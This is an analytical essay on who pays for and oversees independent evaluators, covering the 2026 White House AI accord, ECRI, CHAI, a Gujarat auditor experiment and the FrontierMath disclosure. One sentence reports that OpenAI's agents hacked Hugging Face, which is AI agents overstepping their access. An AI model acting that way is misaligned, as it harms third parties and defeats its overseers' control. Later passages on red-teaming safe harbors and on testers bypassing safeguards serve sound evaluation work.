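On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. The two-page document sets out four layers of control for frontier models, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

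- The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

The accord created no new legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding", and the White House announced no way to enforce it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

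The accord had no dates until December 3, when the signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) met the administration's AI task force. They agreed to "hire an external auditor" by December 31, 2026, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for their controls and aim to have held a board committee meeting on compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

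A company has to hire its auditor a month before it has to have the standards that the auditor would check, so it could meet the December deadline just by signing a contract.

Each company chooses its own auditor. Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord does not define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore both keep the promise with audits of very different quality. An auditor might agree to a narrow scope, find nothing wrong within it, and leave customers thinking the whole system had passed. The gap in the accord is real, though Desai runs Schellman, which would gain from rules that favour accredited firms like itself.

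The first appointments show how broadly the commitment can be interpreted. Anthropic announced in October that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access", that METR would publish its risk assessments, and that SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture were also working as evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says an evaluator should hold no equity in the company it evaluates and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture has a business group that sells services built on Anthropic's models, under a partnership from December 2025. That group is a small part of a very large firm, so whether Accenture meets this standard depends on how much dependence Anthropic would tolerate, which the accord leaves to Anthropic.

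OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16, including METR and Apollo Research, and says this fulfils its commitment under the accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers the assessors good choices and thinks OpenAI has plausibly satisfied the accord. But Mowshowitz argues that the arrangement falls short of the promise OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made on September 12 to give evaluators the same access as an employee.

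Both companies chose METR, which takes no money from either, so they have not hired it in the usual sense. Charitable foundations are paying for checks that help two of the world's richest companies keep a promise to the president. This helps METR stay independent, but it is a strange use of charity and would be hard to extend. METR lists only about two dozen technical staff. If the other four signatories wanted the same service, METR would have to turn some of them away or do the work less thoroughly, and those companies would probably go to firms that charge.

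State law may soon increase the demand. An Illinois statute requires audits of AI developers, but a newspaper column reprinted in Bramwell's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026) objects that the profession the statute describes does not exist. Accountants are trying to create it. According to Desai, the AICPA (their American professional body) and AIUC (the insurer that donates to AVERI) now jointly offer a standard review of a company's security controls combined with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents.

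Supporters of such audits often compare them to financial auditing, but financial auditors have a supervisor. After Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms and can fine them or bar them from the work. Medicare oversees the Joint Commission in a similar way. The accord has no such body. Brundage wants one for AI. Until it exists, an auditor that passes everyone risks little except its reputation.

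### CHAI's assurance laboratories

Health care has already had a dispute over who should test AI. In December 2023, an article in the medical journal JAMA by leaders of the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) and two federal officials proposed a national network of "assurance laboratories". A developer would take its model to a laboratory, which would test it on patient data from several places and report how well it worked for different groups of patients. Hospitals could then compare products without each running its own trial.

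The plan addressed a shortage of data and statisticians at small hospitals, which can't find out on their own whether a model trained in Boston, for example, will do badly in rural Texas. Large academic hospitals have both, so CHAI expected them to host many of the laboratories.

Those hospitals were also CHAI's leading members. Mayo Clinic, Duke, Stanford and Johns Hopkins helped start the coalition, along with Microsoft and Google, and members' dues helped fund it. Several of these organizations build or sell health AI. A start-up might therefore have had to pay a laboratory run by a competitor, and show that competitor an unreleased product, before hospitals would consider buying it.

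Republican members of Congress raised this objection in 2024, and the health department took it up after the change of administration. In October 2025 its deputy secretary, Jim O'Neill, publicly distanced the department from CHAI. Officials argued that the coalition would let large hospitals and technology companies control the market and keep smaller companies out.

CHAI could answer that it had thousands of members, many of them small, and that its draft rules for certifying laboratories required the laboratories to disclose conflicts of interest with developers. But disclosure would only let a start-up know that its examiner was a rival, and would not remove the conflict. The critics' case was also weak because they did not say who else had the patient data. Without an answer, the likely alternative to testing by incumbents was no shared testing.

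CHAI has since moved away from the national network. It publishes guidance, including some with the Joint Commission, and a standard "model card" on which developers describe what a product does, what data they trained it on and where it is likely to fail. The cards help hospitals ask better questions, but they are not independent tests because developers fill them in themselves.

ECRI would have been less vulnerable to the same criticism because it does not make or sell AI tools. It would still have needed patient data from hospitals, but giving data to a neutral tester does not let a hospital grade its competitors.

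### A common fund

Developers could also pay for evaluation without choosing the evaluator. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that each leading company put 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. A company that spends $19 billion to $100 billion a year would contribute about $10 million to $50 million, which the paper compares to what a large listed company pays its financial auditors. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, decide which assessors qualify, and select and pay the assessor for each company. Assessors would rotate after a set period and have a protected way to report interference.

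Six companies paying at those rates would provide $60 million to $300 million a year. ECRI's whole operation cost $83 million in 2024, so even the low end would support a serious organization. The main attraction is that the developer would not be the assessor's client, so the assessor could publish a harsh report without losing business.

The companies would still be the only large source of money. If one of six equal contributors left in anger, the fund would lose 17% of its income, whereas ECRI would lose very little if an ordinary hospital left. All six would also prefer tests that nobody fails, like the eight pump manufacturers in the earlier example. Koivula and Tlaie want civil society groups to have a say in the fund, which would help, but they also suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, set up the fund and provide the first money.

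Capital spending is also a poor basis for the charge, because some developers rent much of their computing power from cloud companies, and rent counts as an operating cost. A developer could build a very dangerous model on rented machines and owe the fund almost nothing. A charge on all computing costs, whether the machines are rented or owned, would be harder to avoid.

Most of these weaknesses arise because the fund is voluntary. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry body that would test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed one in July, modelled on FINRA, which supervises American stockbrokers. FINRA is funded by fees from the firms it supervises, but a broker that deals with the public cannot simply resign from it, and a federal regulator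 oversees its rules. An AI version would resemble Pennsylvania's levy on hospitals if it were backed by law, but otherwise it would be closer to a trade association.

### Could buyers pay?

Koivula and Tlaie begin their case for a developers' fund with the German inspection associations known as TÜV. After a boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 businessmen founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. Because these businessmen owned the boilers but didn't make them, the history better supports making buyers pay than developers.

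In some ways, AI suits that funding model better than medical devices do. A few developers supply the AI models behind thousands of products, so a bank, a school district and a hospital may all depend on the same one and benefit from knowing its faults. The cost per buyer would also be small. AVERI's planned budget is $6.5 million a year, and if 3,000 hospitals shared the cost of a team that size, each would pay about $2,200. ECRI already has the members, the sales staff and a record of assessing AI tools.

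Buyers also have reasons to want the information. Kahn describes three groups that might push for audits: large companies that build on AI models, insurers that cover them, and investors who fear a fall in the developer's share price. But Brundage expects all three to demand that the developer get an audit, so the developer would choose and pay the auditor. This is easier to organize than a subscription, but it loses the main benefit of involving buyers.

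One difficulty is that AI products change quickly. Suppose that comparing AI scribes costs $300,000, as the pump comparison did in the earlier example. If a pump stays the same for five years, keeping it tested costs each of 3,000 hospitals $20 a year. If the scribes' vendors change the underlying model every four months and each change requires a full new test, each hospital's cost rises to $300 a year. A hospital can afford that, but it gets less for its money, because a report that takes three months to produce describes a product that will be replaced a month later. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them, so the delay may get worse.

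Buyers of the same model may also want different things from it, whereas every hospital wants a pump to deliver the dose on its display. A hospital wants a model that never invents a drug allergy, a software company wants one that never deletes a database, and neither would pay much for the other's test. The natural group of subscribers is therefore buyers who use a product for the same job, such as hospitals that use AI scribes and probably law firms that use AI research tools, rather than all users of AI.

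The harder problem is that buyers do not bear all of the harm. When a bad pump injures a patient, the hospital faces the lawsuit. But METR studies whether developers might lose control of their most advanced AI agents, and much of that danger falls on people who are not customers. In 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Duball reports that the incident led to a class action against OpenAI. A hospital that used OpenAI's models for paperwork lost nothing, and a subscription report on that use would not have covered the risk.

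Insurers could close part of this gap, since they pay for harm to third parties when their policies cover it. They are also few and large, so they would be easier to organize than thousands of hospitals. But an insurer only cares about losses it has agreed to cover, and Koivula and Tlaie concede that AI's risks may be too widespread for ordinary insurance. One faulty model can fail for all its users at once, whereas fires rarely destroy two hospitals on the same day. Koivula and Tlaie also argue that insurers will have little reason to reward good evaluations until the law makes clear who is liable.

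Public purchasers have the broadest interest, because a government pays for the emergency services and the hospital beds whether or not it bought the product. A large health service or defence ministry could subscribe for everyone and require the results to be free to read. That arrangement would carry the same political risk that ended the federal guideline library in 2018.

A subscription evaluator for AI tools in hospitals is realistic, and ECRI is close to being one. Insurers and large corporate buyers might support similar services for other common uses. Tests for dangers to people other than the buyer, especially in models not yet on sale, will need funding from donors, taxes or a compulsory charge on developers.

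## Rules that keep evaluators independent of vendors

An evaluator funded entirely by hospitals may still employ an engineer who owns shares in a pump company or hopes to work for one. ECRI has had rules against such conflicts since 1971, the year it published its resuscitator results.

### ECRI's rules

According to ECRI's *Conflict of Interest*, the organization accepts no grants, gifts, finder's fees (payments for steering a buyer to a seller) or consulting projects from device or drug companies. It accepts no advertising from anyone. Its employees may not own shares in device or drug companies, and ECRI checks their federal tax returns for such holdings. Companies may not use ECRI's name or studies to promote their products.

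| Rule | What it prevents | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| No grants or gifts | Going easy on a donor | Free loans of equipment for testing |
| No consulting | Judging a product that ECRI helped to design | Sales of data to manufacturers |
| No finder's fees | Recommending a product for commission | Honest but mistaken favourites |
| No advertising | Threats to withdraw advertising | Other threats, such as lawsuits |
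| No staff shareholdings | Personal profit from a good rating | Relatives' shares and hopes of a future job |
| No use in marketing | Selective quotation, and income from good ratings | Manufacturers' wish for publicity |

A case in Shaw (2008), *Evaluating The Evaluators Of Medical Devices*, shows why the advertising rule matters. A trade publication commissioned the infection-control specialist Lawrence Muscarella to write about whether hospitals should leave endoscopes wet after disinfecting them. His conclusion went against a method used by one of the publication's major advertisers, and the article never appeared. This is Muscarella's account, but a publication without advertisers would not have had that reason to drop it.

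Shaw also criticised an unnamed device-testing institute for borrowing equipment from manufacturers, who could tune it to perform unusually well in tests. Shaw's company makes instruments, but the objection applies to ECRI, which asks manufacturers to lend it equipment free of charge. A loan is worth much less to an evaluator than a gift because the evaluator has to return the device, but it still leaves the evaluator dependent on the manufacturer's goodwill.

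The marketing rule is less strict than it used to be. ECRI's web page *Independent Device Evaluation* (2026) allows suppliers to tell customers that ECRI has evaluated their product and to give them the title, date and a link. Suppliers may also quote ECRI's findings in advertisements with written approval, but they may not quote selectively or imply an endorsement. ECRI also uses publicity to attract manufacturers. Its leaflet *Advantages of Working with the Device Evaluation Program* (2021) listed "market exposure" to more than 5,000 members and clients as a benefit of taking part.

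### How ECRI enforces them

Every ECRI employee and trustee must certify each year that they have no conflicts of interest beyond those ECRI has already ruled on. According to ECRI's 2020 tax filing, the general counsel and the vice president of finance review the certificates. Staff must report new conflicts during the year, and there is a hotline for reporting violations. The board can act against anyone who breaks the policy.

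This fairly ordinary procedure permits some conflicts as long as the reviewers know about them, and the reviewers are colleagues of the people they review. The board adds some independence, since ECRI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2022 lists seven of its eight voting trustees as independent. On that form, "independent" mostly means that a trustee has no financial dealings with ECRI, so a retired device executive could qualify.

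Examining tax returns is much less common, and it misses some shareholdings. An American tax return shows dividends and the profit or loss on shares sold, but not unsold shares that pay no dividend or shares in most retirement accounts. The check is also slow. An engineer who bought shares in January 2025 and received a dividend that spring would not have had to report the dividend until April 2026. The main benefit is probably deterrence, because an employee who hides shares has to worry that any future dividend or sale will reveal them.

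It is unclear whether ECRI still does this. The page containing the rule was online in September 2025, but it uses the name "ECRI Institute", which the organization has dropped. The bans on gifts, advertising, finder's fees and consulting have better support, because ECRI repeated them in 2024 in *Manufacturers*, a page for device makers. In 2026 ECRI still claimed to have the industry's strictest policy and said it also covered "emotional and intellectual conflicts", but did not explain how it detects them.

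None of these published rules covers hiring from device makers. ECRI's *About Us* shows that Schabacker, the chief executive, was previously chief scientific officer at Baxter, and that the chief medical officer, Dheerendra Kommala, was a vice president there. Baxter makes infusion pumps, which ECRI evaluates. The chief financial officer recently worked at another device company. People who have worked for manufacturers know how products go wrong and how companies respond to complaints, and an evaluator that refused to hire them would lose that knowledge. It would lose much less if it only kept them out of evaluations of their former employer's products for a few years.

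### Market intelligence for manufacturers

Despite these rules, ECRI also sold information to the companies whose products it judged. In late 2025 it was advertising Manufacturer Insights, a service that promised to help device makers "boost growth" with price benchmarks, product comparisons, clinical evidence and early notice of market disruptions. ECRI's experts would also compare a client's data with the market. The service's page quoted praise from an unnamed Fortune 500 manufacturer, so at least one large company seems to have bought it.

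The data came from more than 3,500 healthcare facilities and covered $74 billion of spending. ECRI apparently used the same data in a service for hospitals, which it described as containing proposed and actual spending from more than 3,000 facilities. Hospitals shared what they paid so they could negotiate better prices, and ECRI then sold market intelligence to the companies they were negotiating with.

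Suppose a manufacturer sells a pump for $3,000 and learns that hospitals pay an average of $3,600 for comparable pumps. It could raise its price to $3,500 and still charge less than the average. A hospital buying 200 pumps would then pay $100,000 more. The information could also push prices down, if a manufacturer learned that it was losing sales because it charged too much. Which effect is larger depends on how detailed the data are and how much manufacturers compete.

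Whether the service broke ECRI's rules depends on what counts as consulting. A standard data subscription probably doesn't, and on the same 2024 page where it ruled out consulting for manufacturers, ECRI invited them to look at its market trend data. But a "deep dive analysis" of one company's position, written by ECRI's experts to help it grow, is hard to distinguish from a consulting project. It also creates the problem the rule was meant to prevent, because a manufacturer could cancel its contract after a bad rating. There is no public evidence that any rating changed as a result. ECRI has not published its income from the service, so outsiders can't tell how much money was at risk.

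The service probably moved to Staritas in April 2026, since it depended on the spending data that ECRI spun off, but neither ECRI's announcement nor the list of transferred tools in Arnett's *How Staritas Plans to Reshape HTM Decision Making* mentions it. If it did move, ECRI's staff no longer have to please those customers, but ECRI would still benefit from sales to manufacturers through its stake in Staritas. The two organizations' products also overlap. In May 2026, ECRI was still offering its device evaluations to subscribers of Capital Guide, one of the tools on Arnett's list.

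ECRI continued to market services to device makers after the spin-off. In October 2026, its *Industry* page offered to help manufacturers "strengthen product development and market-access strategies" and listed services including customized research, device evaluation and patient safety consulting. The page is also for insurers and health plans, so ECRI may sell some of these services only to them. But if device makers can commission any of this work, ECRI has abandoned its ban on consulting in practice. ECRI could clarify this by publishing a list of what manufacturers may buy and how much they spend.

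### Consulting at ISMP and the Joint Commission

ECRI's takeover of ISMP added another exception. ISMP's subsidiary Med-ERRS had checked names and labels for drug makers. ECRI's 2020 tax filing lists an ISMP subsidiary called The Medication Safety Board, which did "product evaluation of pharmaceuticals" and appears to be Med-ERRS under a new name. If drug makers were still paying for this work, then ECRI, which refused all consulting for drug companies, owned through ISMP a company whose business was almost entirely such consulting.

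This kind of work is valuable because it can catch look-alike drug names before pharmacists start to confuse them, and few organizations know as much about such mistakes as ISMP. But if ISMP's subsidiary has approved a name and nurses then report mix-ups, ISMP has to criticise a name that its own company was paid to check. Using separate staff helps, but both organizations would still be embarrassed.

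The Joint Commission has a larger version of the same problem. Its affiliate, Joint Commission Resources, sells hospitals advice on meeting the standards that the Commission inspects them against. Critics object that hospitals may buy the advice hoping for an easier inspection, and that inspectors may be reluctant to fail a hospital that the affiliate has coached.

Since 1987, the Commission has had a firewall that bars the consulting arm from telling it which hospitals are clients, so inspectors should not know whom to favour. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, examined the arrangement in 2006, described the safeguards and advised both organizations to keep reviewing them. A firewall of this kind can stop an inspector from favouring a particular client, but it does not remove the group's general interest in standards that are complicated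 enough for hospitals to need help with.

Pressure grew after The Wall Street Journal reported in 2017 that the Commission rarely withdrew accreditation, even from hospitals where government inspectors had found serious violations of safety rules. The low rate of withdrawals may have had little to do with consulting, since hospitals also pay for the inspections. Medicare asked for public comments on accreditors' consulting work in December 2018 and proposed a rule in February 2024. The rule would bar accreditors and their affiliates from selling consulting to a hospital before its first inspection, in the 12 months before a repeat inspection, or in response to a complaint.

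The proposal would leave consulting legal for about two years of a three-year inspection cycle. It would also be hard to combine with the firewall, because consultants would need to know roughly when the next inspection was due to obey the 12-month limit. Inspections are supposed to be a surprise, and a hospital whose consultants suddenly became unavailable could guess that inspectors were coming. A complete ban on consulting for hospitals that the same group accredits would be simpler. After Enron, Congress similarly barred financial auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to companies they audit.

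### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that an auditor's incentives affect its findings comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. The state required plants likely to pollute heavily to have a private auditor measure their emissions every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative on 473 plants over two years. About half the plants kept the old system. For the others, the researchers and the state's pollution regulator made several changes:

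- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, which was enough to cover proper measurements and a modest profit.
- Independent technicians went back to some of the plants, chosen at random, and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust). Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, which suggests that auditors had picked a number that would pass.

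Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a standard. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so hiring more honest people does not fully explain the improvement. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear once the regulator knew the truth. In 2015 the regulator made random assignment part of its normal rules.

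People who want to stop AI developers from paying their own auditors can reasonably cite this experiment, but it did not test payment separately, because each plant got either all of the changes or none of them. Auditors may have become honest because the plant could no longer dismiss them, because the fee now covered the work, or because someone might repeat their measurements. Re-checks alone might have been enough, even with the plants still paying. Centrally paid auditors might also have made up readings without visiting the plant if nobody had checked their work.

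To separate the effects of the three changes, the researchers would have needed more groups, such as plants with central payment but no re-checks. Testing every combination would have required eight groups of about 59 plants each. The researchers chose to test whether the whole package worked, which was more useful to the regulator.

Koivula and Tlaie proposed a common fund for AI assessments, but it resembles only part of the Gujarat system, and the experiment does not show that this part works without re-checks. The re-checks need not be frequent. If inspectors repeat a random 20% of an auditor's measurements, an auditor who falsifies five measurements has a 67% chance of being caught.

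Some AI evaluations would be easy to re-check, and others would be very hard. A second team can rerun an automated test if the developer keeps the same version of the model available, but would find it harder to repeat an auditor's judgement that a company's managers take safety seriously. The effect on pollution also depended on a regulator with the power to punish plants, and the White House accord has no equivalent.

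### Shares and jobs in AI evaluation

AI evaluators need a rule on shareholdings even more than ECRI does, because many of the people qualified to test advanced models have worked for the companies that build them and were paid partly in shares. If an evaluator's employee still held $2 million of shares in a former employer, a critical report that lowered the share price by 5% would cost that person $100,000. Evaluators with early access to models also learn things that could move the share price, so they could profit by trading before they publish.

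Britain set a useful precedent in 2023 when the new chair of its AI task force, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most AI products. Anthropic's standard, that an evaluator should hold no equity in the company it evaluates, would need to cover individual staff to have the same effect.

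ECRI's tax-return check would work badly for AI evaluators. Shares in a young company usually pay no dividends, and an employee may hold them for years without selling, so they may not appear on a tax return. Share options may not appear either until the owner uses them. An AI evaluator would do better to ask staff for statements from their brokers and former employers. Staff who can't sell their shares because the company is private and restricts sales could work on other developers' models until they can sell.

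Moving between developers and evaluators creates a similar conflict, even for people who own no shares. Barnes of METR, like Brundage, used to work at OpenAI, and the UK AI Security Institute has hired senior staff from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Such hiring gives evaluators staff who understand the models. The conflict is probably worse when people move from evaluators to developers, since an evaluator who hopes for a much better-paid job at a developer has a reason not to offend it.

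*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends cooling-off periods for people moving between auditors and AI companies in either direction, compulsory disclosure of financial relationships, and standard contract terms so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. A cooling-off period is less of a burden for people who can do useful work elsewhere in the meantime. With six large developers, a former OpenAI employee barred only from evaluating OpenAI could still evaluate the other five, whereas a two-year ban on evaluating any of them would drive away many of the best candidates.

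Friendships and marriages matter too, because the field is small. For example, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and later joined Anthropic. These ties were public knowledge, so readers could take them into account. ECRI's rule on emotional conflicts would apply to such cases, but an evaluator that barred everyone with a friend at a developer might be unable to find staff.

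### The FrontierMath disclosure

In November 2024 Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems for testing AI models. On December 20 OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of them, up from no more than 2% for earlier models. Epoch updated its paper the same day to acknowledge OpenAI's support for the project, which some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about.

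After complaints on the forum LessWrong in January 2025, Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, admitted that it had been a mistake not to tell the contributors. He said Epoch's contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. Epoch then disclosed that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. OpenAI had access to the problems and their solutions, except for 50 solutions that Epoch was holding back, and had agreed verbally not to train its models on this material.

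The 50 problems offered some protection. If OpenAI had trained a model on the other 250, the model should have done worse on the 50 whose solutions it had never seen. But with such a small sample, a model that solves about 25% of problems would have to show a gap of about 13 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. The held-back problems could therefore expose large-scale cheating but not a modest advantage.

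In April 2025 Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released to the public, and it solved about 10% of the problems. The released model was different from the one announced in December, OpenAI had probably let the December model use more computing power, and Epoch used an updated set of problems, so the lower score does not show that OpenAI cheated. But because OpenAI had paid for the test and could see most of the answers, people had more reason to suspect cheating.

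ECRI's ban on consulting would have ruled out the contract, and FrontierMath might have been smaller or might not have existed. A much milder rule, against signing contracts that hide who is paying, would have avoided most of the damage. The mathematicians could have decided whether to work on a project for OpenAI, and readers could have judged the 25% score knowing that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. A cooling-off rule might also have applied, because Besiroglu left Epoch that April to co-found Mechanize, a start-up that builds training environments for AI.

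### Who inspects the auditors?

Nobody oversees ECRI's evaluations as Medicare oversees the Joint Commission. ECRI has instead relied on its members, who can cancel, and on manufacturers, who complain about errors. An AI auditor chosen by the developer has no such members, and the developer will rarely complain that a report is too favorable. This is why Brundage wants an equivalent of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board and *Frontier AI Auditing* lists "credible oversight of auditors" first among the conditions for its plan. The paper's co-authors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, whose work such a body would presumably inspect.

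The accounting board inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Its inspectors choose some of each firm's past audits and check whether the evidence justified the conclusion. In 2023 they found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence in 46% of the audits they reviewed. Inspectors pick risky audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Still, these firms had been inspected for about twenty years, and an AI auditor with no inspector is unlikely to be more careful.

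An inspector can have conflicts of interest too. In 2015 an employee of the accounting board left for KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, and took confidential information about which audits the board planned to inspect. KPMG got more from other leaks and used it to revise its audit files before the inspections. It paid $50 million in 2019 to settle the case. A body that oversees AI auditors would recruit from an even smaller pool, so it would need its own cooling-off rule from the start.

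Independent funding is easier to arrange. Listed companies and stockbrokers pay for the accounting board through a compulsory fee, so the audit firms it inspects cannot cut its budget. AI developers could pay a similar fee, but Congress would have to impose it, so evaluators would still face political risk. In 2025 the House passed a bill that would have abolished the accounting board and given its work to the Securities and Exchange Commission, though the Senate dropped that provision.

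The shortage of experts is a bigger obstacle, because every specialist who joins an inspector leaves one fewer to carry out audits. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has some of the right people, but it also tests models itself and would be judging organizations that do similar work. Accreditation bodies already check firms that certify companies' AI management systems, but they mainly look at whether the certifier followed the right procedure. Those checks would not reveal that a model test had produced the wrong result.

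A small inspectorate could still review every audit, because there are so few leading developers. If each of the six companies in the accord had two audits a year, there would be only 12 to review. The inspectorate could publish each auditor's financial ties to the developer and rerun a random sample of the tests without telling the auditor in advance which ones. Rerunning tests would require developers to keep the tested version of each model and give the inspectors the same access that the auditor had.

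## Access to products and freedom to publish findings

Manufacturers that lend ECRI devices for its comparisons may comment on the test method and review the results before they are published, but ECRI's terms mention no right to block publication.

Manufacturers can also refuse to lend equipment, because ECRI does not certify products and they can sell without its approval. A company has more reason to lend a good pump than a bad one, so if ECRI tested only equipment that manufacturers chose to lend, its ratings would tend to miss the worst products.

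If a manufacturer refuses to supply a device, an evaluator can still test it by buying or renting one, or by borrowing one from a hospital. Buying is practical for an infusion pump that costs a few thousand dollars, but not for a scanner that costs more than a million. ECRI's public description of its program does not cover refusals, so it is unclear how often ECRI obtains devices in these ways.

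A hospital that owns a pump can normally hand it to anyone, and ECRI's accident investigators already examine hospitals' own equipment. Unlike a pump lent by the manufacturer, one from a ward cannot have been tuned for the test. But it may be worn, badly maintained or running old software, and the manufacturer will probably blame the hospital for a poor result. Testing several units from different hospitals would partly answer that objection. Leased equipment is harder to borrow, and the licence for a device's software may limit what a hospital can do with it.

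### The Guidant lawsuit

Contracts also led to a long dispute over ECRI's right to publish prices, rather than safety findings. ECRI had run PriceGuide, one of its price-benchmarking services, for more than ten years. Guidant, which made pacemakers and implantable defibrillators, considered its prices confidential under its contracts with hospitals. According to OR Manager's *Lawsuits over device pricing settled* (2008), ECRI sued in 2006 for the right to publish, and Guidant countersued, accusing ECRI of interfering with those contracts. Boston Scientific inherited the dispute when it acquired Guidant's heart-device business.

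ECRI had not signed any of the contracts. InfoCommerce Group's *Case Settles with Nothing Settled* reports an industry theory that the company pursued ECRI because it did not want to offend the hospitals, its customers. American courts can hold an outsider liable for knowingly inducing someone to break a contract, so a publisher that has received a complaint is in a weaker position than one that never knew about the secrecy clause. ECRI responded that the figures were accurate and that hospitals had provided them voluntarily.

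The two sides settled in November 2007, shortly before the trial, on undisclosed terms, so no court decided whether ECRI could publish the prices. ECRI said it would continue the service and keep advising subscribers to check their contracts, which left much of the legal risk with the hospitals. Senators Charles Grassley and Arlen Specter had proposed a bill requiring companies to report average and median prices for certain implants, which the government would publish every quarter. Congress never passed it.

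An implantable defibrillator could cost $25,000, so its maker had a lot to gain by stopping hospitals from comparing prices. The case is therefore weak evidence that manufacturers would fight as hard over a bad test result. But Guidant's legal argument would work equally well against an evaluator that published a product's faults after a hospital had promised to keep them secret, a promise hospitals did make when they bought software.

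### Gag clauses in health-record software

Hospital staff use electronic health record software to read and write patients' notes, prescriptions and test results. Vendors' contracts often included confidentiality terms, known as gag clauses, that could stop customers from describing problems with the software in public. In 2015 the news outlet Politico obtained 11 contracts from health systems that used six of the largest vendors, and 10 contained clauses that could keep large amounts of information secret. Vendors replied that they only wanted to protect their intellectual property and rarely invoked the clauses. But even an unused clause can worry a hospital's lawyers, especially if it covers screenshots, which are often the best evidence of a confusing display.

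Congress restricted these clauses in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, and a federal rule filled in the details in 2020. Vendors that want federal certification for their health-record software may not restrict what people communicate about its usability, its security or their experience of using it, among other subjects. Users can share screenshots, with some limits. Vendors may not place any limits on hazard reports sent to government agencies, accreditors or Patient Safety Organizations. Vendors also cannot enforce older clauses that conflict with the rule. Hospitals need certified software to avoid cuts in their Medicare payments, so a vendor that lost certification would lose much of its market.

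The rule has gaps that matter for AI. Vendors may still restrict what people disclose about parts of the software that users never see, and about products in testing before release. The rule does not cover a company that sells only an AI scribe and has no certified software. A hospital that buys such a scribe would have to negotiate the right to share the tool's mistakes with an evaluator like ECRI.

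### The Leapfrog lawsuit

An evaluator that is refused information may be tempted to score the refusal as a bad result. Leapfrog did something close to this with hospitals that declined to complete its voluntary survey. It gave them low marks on some safety measures for which it had no survey answers, which lowered their letter grades.

Five Tenet-owned hospitals in the Palm Beach area of Florida sued Leapfrog in 2025 under the state's deceptive and unfair trade practices law. They argued that the grades misled patients and pressured hospitals to take part. The hospitals won, and the court ordered the removal of non-participants, after which D and F grades fell sharply.

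Leapfrog had a reasonable motive, because a hospital with poor safety practices could otherwise avoid a low grade by ignoring the survey. But a patient who sees a D will assume somebody found something wrong. Publishing "declined to answer" instead would have been accurate and still somewhat embarrassing for the hospital. Under the order, bad hospitals can now avoid a low grade by not answering. Leapfrog can't get the answers from anyone else, the way an evaluator can borrow a pump from a willing owner, because only the hospital has them.

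### Testing AI models without permission

Anyone with an account can test a public AI model. But the developer can close the account, whereas a pump manufacturer cannot take back a pump it has sold. Developers' terms of use commonly forbid users to bypass a model's safeguards, which many safety tests try to do. In early 2024 the film artist Reid Southen showed that the image generator Midjourney would produce near-copies of frames from well-known films. Midjourney banned Southen's account, and banned another after further results came out.

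*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed two protections for people who test models in good faith. Developers would promise not to sue testers who followed the company's rules for reporting vulnerabilities. They would also protect testers' accounts from suspension, for example by letting universities vouch for researchers in advance or by offering an independent appeal. Advance vetting would make it harder for criminals to pose as researchers, but it would also favour people at well-known institutions over those without such ties, such as Southen.

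American law gives testers only partial protection. Since 2022 the Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research as computer crime, but the policy does not stop developers from suing, and a test for biased or medically dangerous answers may not count as security research. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption for AI safety research from the ban on breaking digital locks. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further by committing its signatories not to retaliate against independent evaluators for testing models and publishing the findings, as long as the evaluators act responsibly.

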